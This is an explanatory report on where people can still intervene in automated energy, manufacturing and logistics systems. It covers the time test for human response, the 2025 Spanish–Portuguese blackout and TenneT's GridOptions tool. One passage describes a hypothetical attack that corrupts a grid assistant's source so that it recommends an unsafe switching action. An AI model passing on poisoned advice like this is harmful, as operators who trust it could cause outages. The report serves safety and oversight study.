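# Where people can still intervene in automated energy, manufacturing and logistics systems

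## What an intervention point is and what makes it work

Automatic controls run much of the world's physical infrastructure. They keep voltage steady on power grids, open and close valves in refineries and move containers in some ports. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Most of this is conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. A smaller part uses artificial intelligence (AI), meaning here models trained on data. People still set the limits, approve some actions, watch screens, press stop buttons, repair equipment and sometimes run the plant by hand. An intervention point is a stage at which a person can change, stop or take over what an automated system does in time to affect the outcome.

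At a depot that fills a storage tank with petrol from a pipeline, a gauge measures the level, a controller compares the reading with a target, and a motorised valve closes when the tank is full. An operator watches the level on a screen and can close the valve early. If the petrol rises too far, an alarm sounds, and if it keeps rising, a separate switch shuts the inlet automatically. That switch is part of a protection system, the fixed automatic equipment that disconnects or shuts down plant when a reading crosses a limit. Engineers in process plants keep this equipment separate from the normal controls and call it a safety instrumented system. The operator at the screen has an intervention point, as did whoever chose the height of the switch, but nobody can intervene at the instant the switch trips.

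### Stages at which people can act

Some chances to intervene at the depot come years before any petrol arrives. Designers fix the size of the tank, the height of the alarms and the maximum flow through the inlet. If the design includes AI, they also decide what the model may access or control. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, use the term bounded deployment for a design that restricts an AI system's authority, its connections and how far its mistakes can spread. A physical lock can also enforce a limit. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a US government manual, advises leaving the keys on controllers and safety systems in the "Run" position unless someone is reprogramming them.

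Once the depot is working, a supervisor may have to approve each transfer before the valve opens. During the transfer, the operator supervises and can slow the flow, and anyone near the emergency stop can end it. Stopping is the most drastic of these options. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework for robots that matches the response to the remaining physical margin. A minor uncertainty calls for reduced speed or a second look, while the loss of a sensor that safety depends on calls for immediate fallback.

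People can also intervene through maintenance and supply, though more slowly. Technicians test the switch, replace the gauge and can keep faulty equipment out of service, while suppliers control spare parts and software updates. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with counterparts in six other countries, tells owners to agree with vendors on when the owner can switch off AI features. People can also intervene during recovery from a failure. NIST describes a plant that steps down from full automation to an emergency mode with operators more involved, and then to manual operation. Manual fallback means running the process by hand or with simpler tools, and it needs people who still know how to do that.

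Researchers define "intervention" differently. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) limits the word to unplanned, temporary control, after which the automation resumes. In one of its examples, the owner of a self-parking car steps between the car and a tree so that the sensors make the car change direction sooner. This definition excludes setting limits and making repairs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues take a broader view in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which includes people who oversee a system in real time, developers who study its behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. The broader view suits industry better because design decisions often determine whether an operator has any chance to intervene later.

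### The layers of a control system

Engineers picture a plant's control system as a stack, with the machinery at the bottom and the business offices at the top. The usual version is the Purdue model, the basis for the International Society of Automation's ISA-95 standard. The table below uses CISA's level numbers and examples of AI. The typical speeds come from NIST and the OPC Foundation's reference page *ISA-95*, which numbers the lowest levels slightly differently.

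| Level | What is there | Typical speed | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Continuous physical process | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Fractions of a second | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory control of a line or process | Fractions of a second to about a minute | Early warning of equipment faults |
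| 3 | Site-wide scheduling, maintenance and production records | Seconds to days | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business planning and company networks | Days to months | Language models and AI agents for office workflows and data analysis |

CISA's definition of AI is broad enough to take in ladder logic, the rule-based code inside ordinary controllers. Here that counts as conventional automation.

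Levels 0 to 2 work through control loops. A sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a set point and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve or breaker makes it. The loops repeat every few milliseconds to every few minutes. NIST's reason for automating them is that people may be unable to meet the timing reliably, which was true long before plants used trained models. The final collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids in April 2025, for instance, took less than a minute. People govern these fast layers indirectly, by choosing set points and limits from the layers above. CISA notes that AI systems may also miss the strict timing that control requires, and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

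### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. Under full automation, also called human out of the loop, nobody takes part in routine decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match these arrangements to jobs in critical infrastructure. They would fully automate millisecond load balancing on a grid and put a person on the loop for predictive maintenance and steady operation. They would keep a person in the loop when restoring service after an outage, since an error there can cause major harm. For crises, they add a fourth arrangement, human in command, in which people set the goals, the limits and the thresholds for escalation. They base these assignments on standards, law and crisis research, and offer no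 plant trials to support them.

One site can use several arrangements at once. At the depot, a person in the loop approves the transfer, a person on the loop supervises the level control, and the high-level switch operates without anyone involved. CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. No person could give approval in time for a task that takes milliseconds, so a strict reading of that advice would leave such a task to conventional automation instead of AI.

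### Nominal and effective control

A person whose approval is required can still approve an unsafe action. Nominal control is the authority a person has on paper, and effective control is the authority that person can use in practice. Thapa and colleagues argue that opacity, speed and delegation to AI widen the gap between the two. In their hypothetical example, a grid company's control room consults an AI assistant. An attacker corrupts one of the assistant's sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. Although a human is in the loop throughout, an operator short of time accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Their review of published work identifies mechanisms of this kind but does not measure how often they occur.

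An operator needs six things to control the petrol tank effectively. The first is information, from an accurate gauge and an alarm that somebody hears. The second is enough understanding to tell a rising fuel level from a faulty instrument. The operator also needs time to respond, the authority to close the valve, and a working physical means of closing it. Finally, the operator must be willing to act, and a company can easily damage that willingness by blaming staff for every needless shutdown.

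This list condenses two frameworks. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that oversight is effective when the overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, so oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles fails if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge condition into whether the relevant signal is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. They also ask whether the overseer is able to intervene and whether the intervention is feasible in the circumstances. Sterz and colleagues say that time pressure undermines knowledge and, in extreme cases, causal power. Time is a separate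 item in the list of six because engineers can measure it.

The frameworks differ on whether the consequences of an intervention affect whether it is a real option. Sterz and colleagues count a stop button that halts an entire production line as a real option even when pressing it would be foolish, and call a broken button a "pseudo-option". Gaube and colleagues include economic cost and disruption among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, describes a harder case, in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. A depot can close its inlet for an hour and lose little, but a grid company cannot switch off a city with so little loss, so the value of its stop button depends heavily on the fallback available.

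People may still oversee machines poorly even when the conditions are met on paper. Sterz and colleagues find mixed results in the research. Operators have caught errors by automated systems, but they have also overridden correct outputs or accepted wrong ones through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Later experiments have examined this bias in grid control rooms. An overseer who must file a report after every override may also let a doubtful output stand. The EU's AI Act nonetheless requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

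### The time test

Intervention can work only if the person finishes before the harm becomes irreversible:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time until irreversible harm

Suppose the pipeline delivers 600 cubic metres an hour, or 10 a minute, and the alarm sounds when the tank has room for another 200. The operator then has 20 minutes to stop the flow. Noticing the alarm takes 1 minute, checking it against a second gauge and sending a colleague to look takes 6, getting a supervisor's permission takes 2, and the slow motorised valve takes 5 to close. The total is 14 minutes, which leaves a margin of 6.

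Now the company raises the flow to 1,000 cubic metres an hour. The same space fills in 12 minutes, so the operator, who still needs 14, can't respond in time. Letting the operator act without permission cuts the response to 12 minutes, which leaves no margin. Lowering the alarm so that it sounds with 300 cubic metres of space left gives the operator 18 minutes and restores the intervention point.

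Real response times are easy to underestimate. Thapa and colleagues count detection, validation of the alert, escalation, approval, the action itself and a final confirmation that the danger is contained. Operators also leave their desks. A staffing method from HSE (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, compares the longest time the control room operator is away with the shortest time in which an unrecoverable scenario could develop. If the alarm starts just as the depot's operator leaves for 10 minutes in the yard, the original 14-minute response becomes 24 and the tank overflows. Even a well-managed alarm provides limited protection. In HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a low-integrity alarm function that relies on an operator's response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. An overflow that would otherwise happen once in 20 years would then happen once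 in 200, at best.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the design of conventional automation in process plants should depend on how quickly failures develop. People can shut a process down by hand if it can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops somewhat faster, operators may still be able to use responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. If it takes only seconds, reliable automatic protection is necessary whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide that protection and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

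The arithmetic also assumes that an alarm alerts operators when the petrol passes the alarm level. That did not happen at Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in December 2005. According to an accident map from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a gauge stuck so often that staff timed tank filling with alarm clocks. The alarms depended on the same gauge, so the fault effectively disabled them, and the independent high-level switch was in the wrong position. The tank overflowed, and by the time a driver smelled petrol and pressed the fire alarm, it was too late to stop the filling early.

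### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge's larger argument is that operators lose practice in the years between emergencies. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, without the daily practice that the easier work used to provide.

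Manual skill declines first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge reasoned that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a novice when taking over, usually when something is already wrong. The studies behind this point compared novices with experts rather than following the same operators before and after automation, so the decline is inferred from the way unused skills fade.

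Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Operators who control a plant by hand also keep a mental picture of its current state, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. Someone summoned by an alarm has to act without that picture. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

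Monitoring is also difficult. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it, and then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

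The argument applies most strongly where automation works best. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at thinking about the process. Where alarms are rare, Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training if managers would not take that idea seriously. Simulators can't be programmed with faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies as well as set responses. The most reliable systems may therefore need the largest training budgets. CISA and its partners also worry that staff who rely on AI will lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They suggest training operators to check its output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage readings and their own senses.

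## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and its first caused by excessively high voltage. The automation involved consisted of conventional relays, generator controls and load-shedding schemes. Less than half an hour earlier, control room staff had intervened and solved a different problem. When the voltage began its final rise, they still had equipment in reserve that could lower it, but somebody had to decide to switch it in, and the grid collapsed within 84 seconds.

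A transmission system operator is a company that runs a high-voltage grid from a control room. Spain's is Red Eléctrica and Portugal's is REN. ENTSO-E, the European association of these companies, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarizes it in detail. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists one panel member each from Red Eléctrica and REN, though the two chairs came from Austria and Hungary. The panel looked for technical causes and left liability to national authorities.

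### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage in a grid is roughly like pressure in a pipe (pv magazine, *An uncomfortable truth*, 2026). Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). If the voltage strays too far from that, protection systems disconnect equipment to prevent damage.

The voltage in an alternating-current grid depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around equipment without doing useful work. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (Mvar) and the power that runs lamps and motors in megawatts (MW). Too much reactive power raises the voltage and too little lowers it, so operators constantly adjust the amount. One of their tools is the shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power. Connecting one lowers the voltage, and disconnecting it raises the voltage again.

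Transmission lines affect the balance too. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, set out the relation, which in simplified form is:

reactive power that a line adds to the grid ≈ BV² − XI²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. Halving the current cuts the second term to a quarter and leaves the first almost unchanged. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage.

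### Which functions were automatic

| Function | How it worked on 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Protection of plants and lines | Automatic: relays disconnected equipment when a reading crossed a limit |
| Load shedding | Automatic: relays disconnected pumps and customers as the frequency fell |
| Fast voltage control | Automatic at some conventional power stations; most wind and solar plants did not respond to voltage |
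| Shunt reactors | Manual: operators decided when to connect and disconnect them |
| Line switching against oscillations | Manual |
| Changes to export schedules | Manual, between Spanish and French operators |
| Restoration | Mostly manual, following plans written in advance |

Fast voltage control was the weakest part of the automation. Slides from Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group, EPRG (2026), count only 10 conventional plants providing it, few of them in the south. Some conventional generators also fell short of the reactive power that the rules required. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing slides, notes that they faced no economic consequence for this. Wind and solar plants mostly ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some transformers could correct the voltage automatically,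 but only after a delay, which engineers build in to avoid unnecessary operation.

### The oscillations and the operators' response

Voltage on the Spanish grid had been unusually variable since about 9:00 that morning. From 12:03 p.m. until about 12:08, power and voltage swung about once every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this oscillation to unstable power electronics in southern Spain. A slower oscillation, with a swing every five seconds, followed from 12:19 to 12:22 as large areas of the European grid moved against each other.

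Oscillations like these can grow until a grid breaks apart, as happened in western North America in August 1996. Operators therefore try to increase damping, a measure of how quickly the swings die away. Spanish and French operators cut Spain's exports to France, and the Spanish control room switched 11 transmission lines into service. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that damping rose from near zero to about 6% in the first episode and about 4% in the second.

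The operators were following a protocol shared by the French and Spanish grid companies, and later simulations support their choice to put more lines in service. When Venkatasubramanian and colleagues disconnected two major lines in models of the western North American grid, damping fell from 8.6% to 7.2% at one hour of the day and from 7.6% to 6.4% at another. Having more lines in service improves damping, but how much depends on which lines they are and how much power is flowing.

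The measures that operators took against the oscillations also raised the voltage. The newly connected lines produced reactive power, and lower exports reduced the current on some lines. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. They had enough time and working controls to stop the oscillations, but the grid was now closer to its upper voltage limits. At 12:32, voltage readings were still below 420 kV, within the normal European range.

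### Eighty-four seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points; over the next 48 seconds large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several provinces |
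| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects and the system collapses |

Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the complete blackout five seconds later, at 12:33:29.

Albustami and Taha use arithmetic to show why a reduction in output raised the voltage. A plant running at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 Mvar of reactive power for each megawatt it produces. When such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also stopped absorbing about 100 Mvar. The generation behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar, all of which was lost when the transformer tripped. Voltage rose further and tripped more plants, which then stopped absorbing reactive power too.

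Protection systems meant to save individual plants from damage spread the failure. Some relays had trip thresholds below the required levels, and others tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable rules. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

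### Why nobody could switch in the reactors

At 12:32 Spain had about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity connected, and operators could not connect the rest quickly enough. To intervene in time, they had to notice the voltage rise, identify it, choose a reactor and connect it before the cascade became self-sustaining. The first trip came 57 seconds after the rise began, and the large losses near Badajoz came 19 seconds after that.

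An operator who took 15 seconds to notice the voltage rise, 30 to understand it, 15 to decide and 10 to switch in a reactor would have needed 70 seconds. That is too late for the generation trip in Granada and only 6 seconds before the one in Badajoz. These times are invented, and they are generous because they assume that the operator needs nobody's permission and that one reactor is enough. The Asian Development Bank's technical note *Voltage, Reactive Power and FACTS for High-VRE Grids* (2026) says of Spain's reserve that "capacity that cannot be activated in time is not capacity". It advises grid companies to time an actual reactor switching, which costs almost nothing.

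Detecting the problem was harder than it appears from the timeline. When the Granada transformer tripped, the transmission voltage there was 417.9 kV, within both Spain's limits and the stricter European ones. Relays often measure voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be higher than any voltage shown in the control room. According to pv magazine's report on the panel's findings, operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying.

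Operators had a better chance to intervene in the ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the final rise. Connecting reactors had helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, so connecting more might have left a larger margin. But operators had little reason to think they should, because the grid companies' calculations showed that the system could survive the loss of any single component, and the voltage had just dipped low enough to make them disconnect reactors.

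Albustami and Taha propose a tool for this earlier stage. It uses a conventional mathematical model of the grid to estimate whether the next trip or switching action would push voltage past any relay's limit before the controls could respond. In simulations, including one of a large grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relays' response time. With that warning, an operator could act minutes ahead if the grid company knew each plant's relay settings, or at least the range they fell within, but in Spain some settings differed from what the rules required.

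Faster switching alone might not have been enough. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors had worked correctly and that static equipment could not replace the dynamic control that some generators had failed to provide. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the panel's findings partly support it. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only generators, direct-current links and STATCOMs could have limited the voltage. STATCOMs are electronic devices that supply or absorb reactive power within a fraction of a second. The panel's simulations also showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Automatic reactors would have helped build that reserve, but nobody has shown that they alone would have prevented the blackout.

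### Why load shedding worked and still failed

Grid frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, falls when demand exceeds generation. When it drops below set levels, load-shedding relays disconnect pumps and groups of customers to bring demand down to what the remaining generators can supply. The relays act without human approval because there is no time to get it. On 28 April, the relays in both countries operated as designed.

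The load shedding addressed the wrong problem, because frequency fell only after high voltage had disconnected the generators. Disconnecting customers does not absorb reactive power, and it can raise the voltage because lines that serve fewer customers carry less current. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel found widespread overvoltages both before and during the load shedding. Disconnecting a neighbourhood can also disconnect its rooftop solar panels, which removes generation the grid needs.

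The panel found in simulations that much higher inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines that slows changes in frequency, would still not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of the European grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes this finding to rebut some commentators who blamed a lack of inertia.

People could have changed how load shedding worked only in the years before the blackout, when they wrote the defence plans. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E, told Reuters that operators had not been studying cascading overvoltage before then (El Destape, *Los operadores de redes eléctricas europeas buscan un mejor control*, 2026). Europe's rules for classifying incidents count high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Spain spent 16 seconds more than 10% above its nominal voltage, according to a section of the final report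 reproduced on a blog (gruizlegal, *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)*, 2026).

### Restoring power

A black start means starting a power station without electricity from the grid. Most stations cannot do it, so restoration plans rely on a few that can, many of them hydroelectric. Each one first supplies a small isolated section of the grid, called an island. Staff then connect customers in blocks, keeping generation and demand in balance at every step, and eventually join the island to its neighbours. Operators can also restore power from the border inward, using electricity from a country whose grid is still running.

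Spain used both methods, working from three main restoration areas and drawing power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to build islands failed, including those in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring zones. Portugal reconnected to the continental grid through Spain at 6:36 p.m. and fully restored its transmission system at 12:22 a.m., almost 12 hours after the collapse. Spain finished restoring its own at about 4:00 a.m., after nearly 16 hours.

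Restoring power depends on people in different companies agreeing on each step. If a distribution company connects too many customers at once, it can force the generator that feeds them to shut down. The transmission operators' voice systems kept working, but those of some distribution companies and generators failed, which slowed restoration. Small solar installations also caused trouble because they could reconnect to a fragile island, and no one in a control room could see or stop them.

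Spain's regulator, the CNMC, later inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. In its report of 30 September 2026, it judged the recovery "swift and effective" but asked Red Eléctrica to check more closely whether the stations needed for a restart are available (described in Sur in English, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). Some stations in the restoration plans were unavailable, so operators used others. Several of the plans dated from 2016 and 2017. The distribution company temporarily lost remote control of some substations and had to send crews to operate them on site, and its contact with Red Eléctrica was intermittent until staff found other channels.

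The inspected stations had all passed their black-start tests, but those tests checked only that a station could start by itself with nothing connected to it. During the blackout, some stations started and then became unstable once they began to supply customers. In some cases the first block of demand was too small for the generator to run properly, and it vibrated and shut down. Nobody had ever rehearsed even a substantial part of the restoration process.

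### What the panel recommended

According to Power Magazine's summary, the panel recommended that transmission operators switch shunt reactors automatically instead of relying on control-room staff. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a softer recommendation, that operators analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. Either way, the panel was responding to a step that people could not complete in time. It also wanted generators to respond to voltage automatically wherever possible, which would deal with the final seconds better than reactors can.

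Other recommendations give people more to do, mostly before an emergency or after one:

- Operators should see the available reserves of reactive power in real time, with alarms that allow for rapid changes in voltage.
- Grid companies should check the protection settings at power plants and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days.
- Black-start stations should undergo realistic tests every three years, including running an island with real demand.
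- Transmission operators, distributors and major grid users should train together for restoration at least every three years.
- Grid operators and key generators should have at least 24 hours of voice communication and remote measurements that do not depend on public telecoms networks.

The panel's recommendations differ with the speed of the task. Restoration took hours and depended on judgement, so the panel asked for more practice and better communications. Voltage control in the last minute left no time for judgement, so the panel preferred automatic equipment. People still choose the thresholds at which a reactor switches, and a badly chosen threshold could also cause problems, since the ADB warns that reactors switch in steps and make the voltage jump.

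The panel's recommendations, all voluntary, also included keeping Spain's grid within the European range of 380 to 420 kV. Aelec, which represents the large electricity companies Iberdrola, Endesa and EDP, had already called for this. It told the news agency EFE that Spain's limit of 435 kV left a margin of only 5 kV before plants disconnected, compared with 20 kV elsewhere, according to Intereconomía's *Red Eléctrica, responsable de control de tensión, según la Aelec* (2025). Red Eléctrica replied that Spanish rules had set the limit at 435 kV since at least 1998, and that a lower limit would multiply costs without guaranteeing that the existing grid could stay below it.

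### What Spain has done since

Most of the visible change concerns generators. In June 2025 the CNMC approved a new version of operating procedure 7.4, which lets wind and solar plants control voltage dynamically, and Red Eléctrica had started testing the first plants by October, according to Strategic Energy's *Red Eléctrica enables the first renewables* (2025). Acosta's *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (2026) reports that a year later 15 gigawatts of renewable capacity had qualified, out of a possible 32.5. A third of that total had joined in the previous three months. The government has also approved a decree that updates the technical requirements for connecting to the grid. Ingenieros.es' *El Gobierno actualiza los requisitos técnicos de conexión* describes it as a measure to strengthen stability.

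In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has relied more on gas plants to stabilise the grid, which costs more. In November 2026 the CNMC cut the company's incentive payment for its 2025 operations by 84%, citing its increased use of gas and its forecasting errors, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The regulator has a reason to control costs that consumers pay, but keeping extra plants running is one of the few precautions operators can take hours ahead, and the penalty may make them slower to take it.

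The dispute over responsibility continues. Cándido reports in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout* that by May 2026 the CNMC had opened 66 proceedings against targets including Red Eléctrica, the large electricity companies and a solar firm. Red Eléctrica maintains that it "did not fail", and says that Spain has carried out or is carrying out many of the panel's recommendations.

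There is less evidence of progress on the two kinds of steps that people carry out. EPRG's slides from June 2026 still described Spain's shunt reactors as manually operated. In September, the CNMC was still asking for the first joint test of a full restoration, including restoration when communications or remote control fail.

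## AI advice in grid control rooms

The relays that spread the Iberian blackout acted within seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each trip. Grid companies are also adding software for decisions that operators have minutes or hours to make. Most of these tools recommend an action and leave a person to carry it out, but in one Chinese county an AI system has sent commands to power stations itself.

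One of the first tools of this kind in a transmission control room is GridOptions, at TenneT, the transmission system operator for the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. It deals with congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. An overloaded line can trip and push its power onto neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Operators can pay power stations to change their output, but that is expensive. It is cheaper to change how lines connect inside a substation. The lines attach to metal bars called busbars, which are joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically in two and reroutes power through the surrounding grid.

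### How GridOptions finds and ranks remedies

The first version, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*, covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Even nine offer a huge number of combinations. If each had one normal layout and four split ones, there would be almost two million. GridOptions allows at most three open couplers at a time, which in this invented example leaves 5,989, still far too many for a person to examine for every hour of the next day. The software narrows them down in six steps:

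1. A fast approximation calculates the load on every line for each permitted layout and each time of day. It does this with all equipment working and again with each component out of service in turn, because the grid must survive the loss of any one of them.
2. The software keeps layouts that stay within safe limits, and favours those that stay there for many hours.
3. It joins layouts into plans for the whole day. Each move from one layout to the next has a cost, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest sequence.
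4. It repeats the search with many different sets of priorities.
5. It groups the plans by the substations they would switch and picks a few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in total.
6. The simulator that the control room already uses checks these plans with a more exact calculation.

In simplified form, the cost in step 3 is:

cost = w₁L₀ + w₂L₁ + w₃S + w₄C + w₅D

L₀ is the line loading when all components are working, and L₁ is the loading after one is lost. S is the number of times operators must switch something, C the number of open couplers, and D the number of changes between one layout and the next. The weights w₁ to w₅ express how much each of these matters.

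Suppose a failure would leave a line at 110% of its limit, and switching two substations would bring it down to 92%. If the penalty is 1 for each percentage point of loading and 5 for each substation switched, doing nothing has a total penalty of 110 and switching has 102, so switching is better. If the penalty for each substation is 10, switching totals 112 and doing nothing is better. GridOptions tries many sets of these weights and shows plans that suit different ones, leaving the trade-off to the operator.

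The first version of the tool contains no model trained on data, so it is conventional automation by the definition used here, although TenneT's researchers call it AI-based. Its developers mention machine learning only as a way to speed it up later. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents two planning algorithms that also rely on search. One uses exact enumeration, and the other improves a population of candidate plans.

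### What the operator sees and decides

The operator reviews the results the evening before the day they cover. A table shows each plan's heaviest line loading, number of substations to switch and number of open couplers, hour by hour. Yellow and red mark loadings above warning thresholds. The default plan keeps every coupler closed, and operators prefer it whenever it is safe. They can open a second table to see which lines each failure would overload, and a drawing of each substation to see which switches would move.

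Operators using GridOptions can sort and filter its plans, choose a different forecast, pick any plan or ignore them all. The tool can't operate switches, so the operator arranges the switching with colleagues, sometimes by telephone. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that operators thought up the remedies themselves before the tool was introduced. The software now does part of that work.

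In TenneT's first deployment, the software calculates each evening how a shortlist of plans would perform the next day. Developers made the shortlist by running the full search for plans on past days and discussing promising ones with operators, and they update it about once a month. TenneT chose not to run the search every evening because it took too long and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar plans before they could safely use them. Operators can reject a plan when developers propose it for the shortlist, without a deadline, and again in the evening.

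The plans themselves are good. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues found that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20% and clearly improved on those operators usually considered. The survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a 2016 study at PJM, a large US grid, in which computed switching solutions outperformed those based on operators' knowledge and earlier offline studies. Both comparisons measure the quality of the plans rather than the decisions people make after seeing them.

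### Tests with TenneT's operators

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed everything without help, the other four asked questions, and nobody failed a task. Their average score for trust in AI tools was a moderate 69 out of 100. Three of them, two chosen because they had done especially well, also rated the workload at zero.

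Recordings show that these three had a useful habit of examining the default plan and finding the overloaded lines before they opened the list of alternatives, so they understood the problem before seeing any proposed solution. They sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew the switching steps. The test included no flawed plans, so it can't show whether operators would notice one. The researchers list this as a subject for further tests.

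*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) is a design study of how operators might work more closely with the tool. It describes the current tool as one-way assistance, because operators receive plans but can't ask for a new one that keeps a particular substation unchanged. In two control-room sessions, senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Their approach depended on how much time they had and how certain the forecast was. Operators have plenty of time a day ahead, when the weather forecasts disagree, but little in real time, when the problem is clear.

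Koster and colleagues designed a different workflow for each timescale. A day ahead, the operator compares forecasts and looks for a plan that works in several of them. Later, the operator fixes one substation's layout, asks for the best plan around it and builds a series of measures in case conditions get worse. After a sudden outage, the operator limits the search to the affected region and to results within five minutes. The study includes a prototype screen but reports no trial of it. The five-minute version would give operators much more influence over the search, but they would have to judge a newly computed plan under pressure, without the monthly review that protects them now.

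### Assistants built on language models

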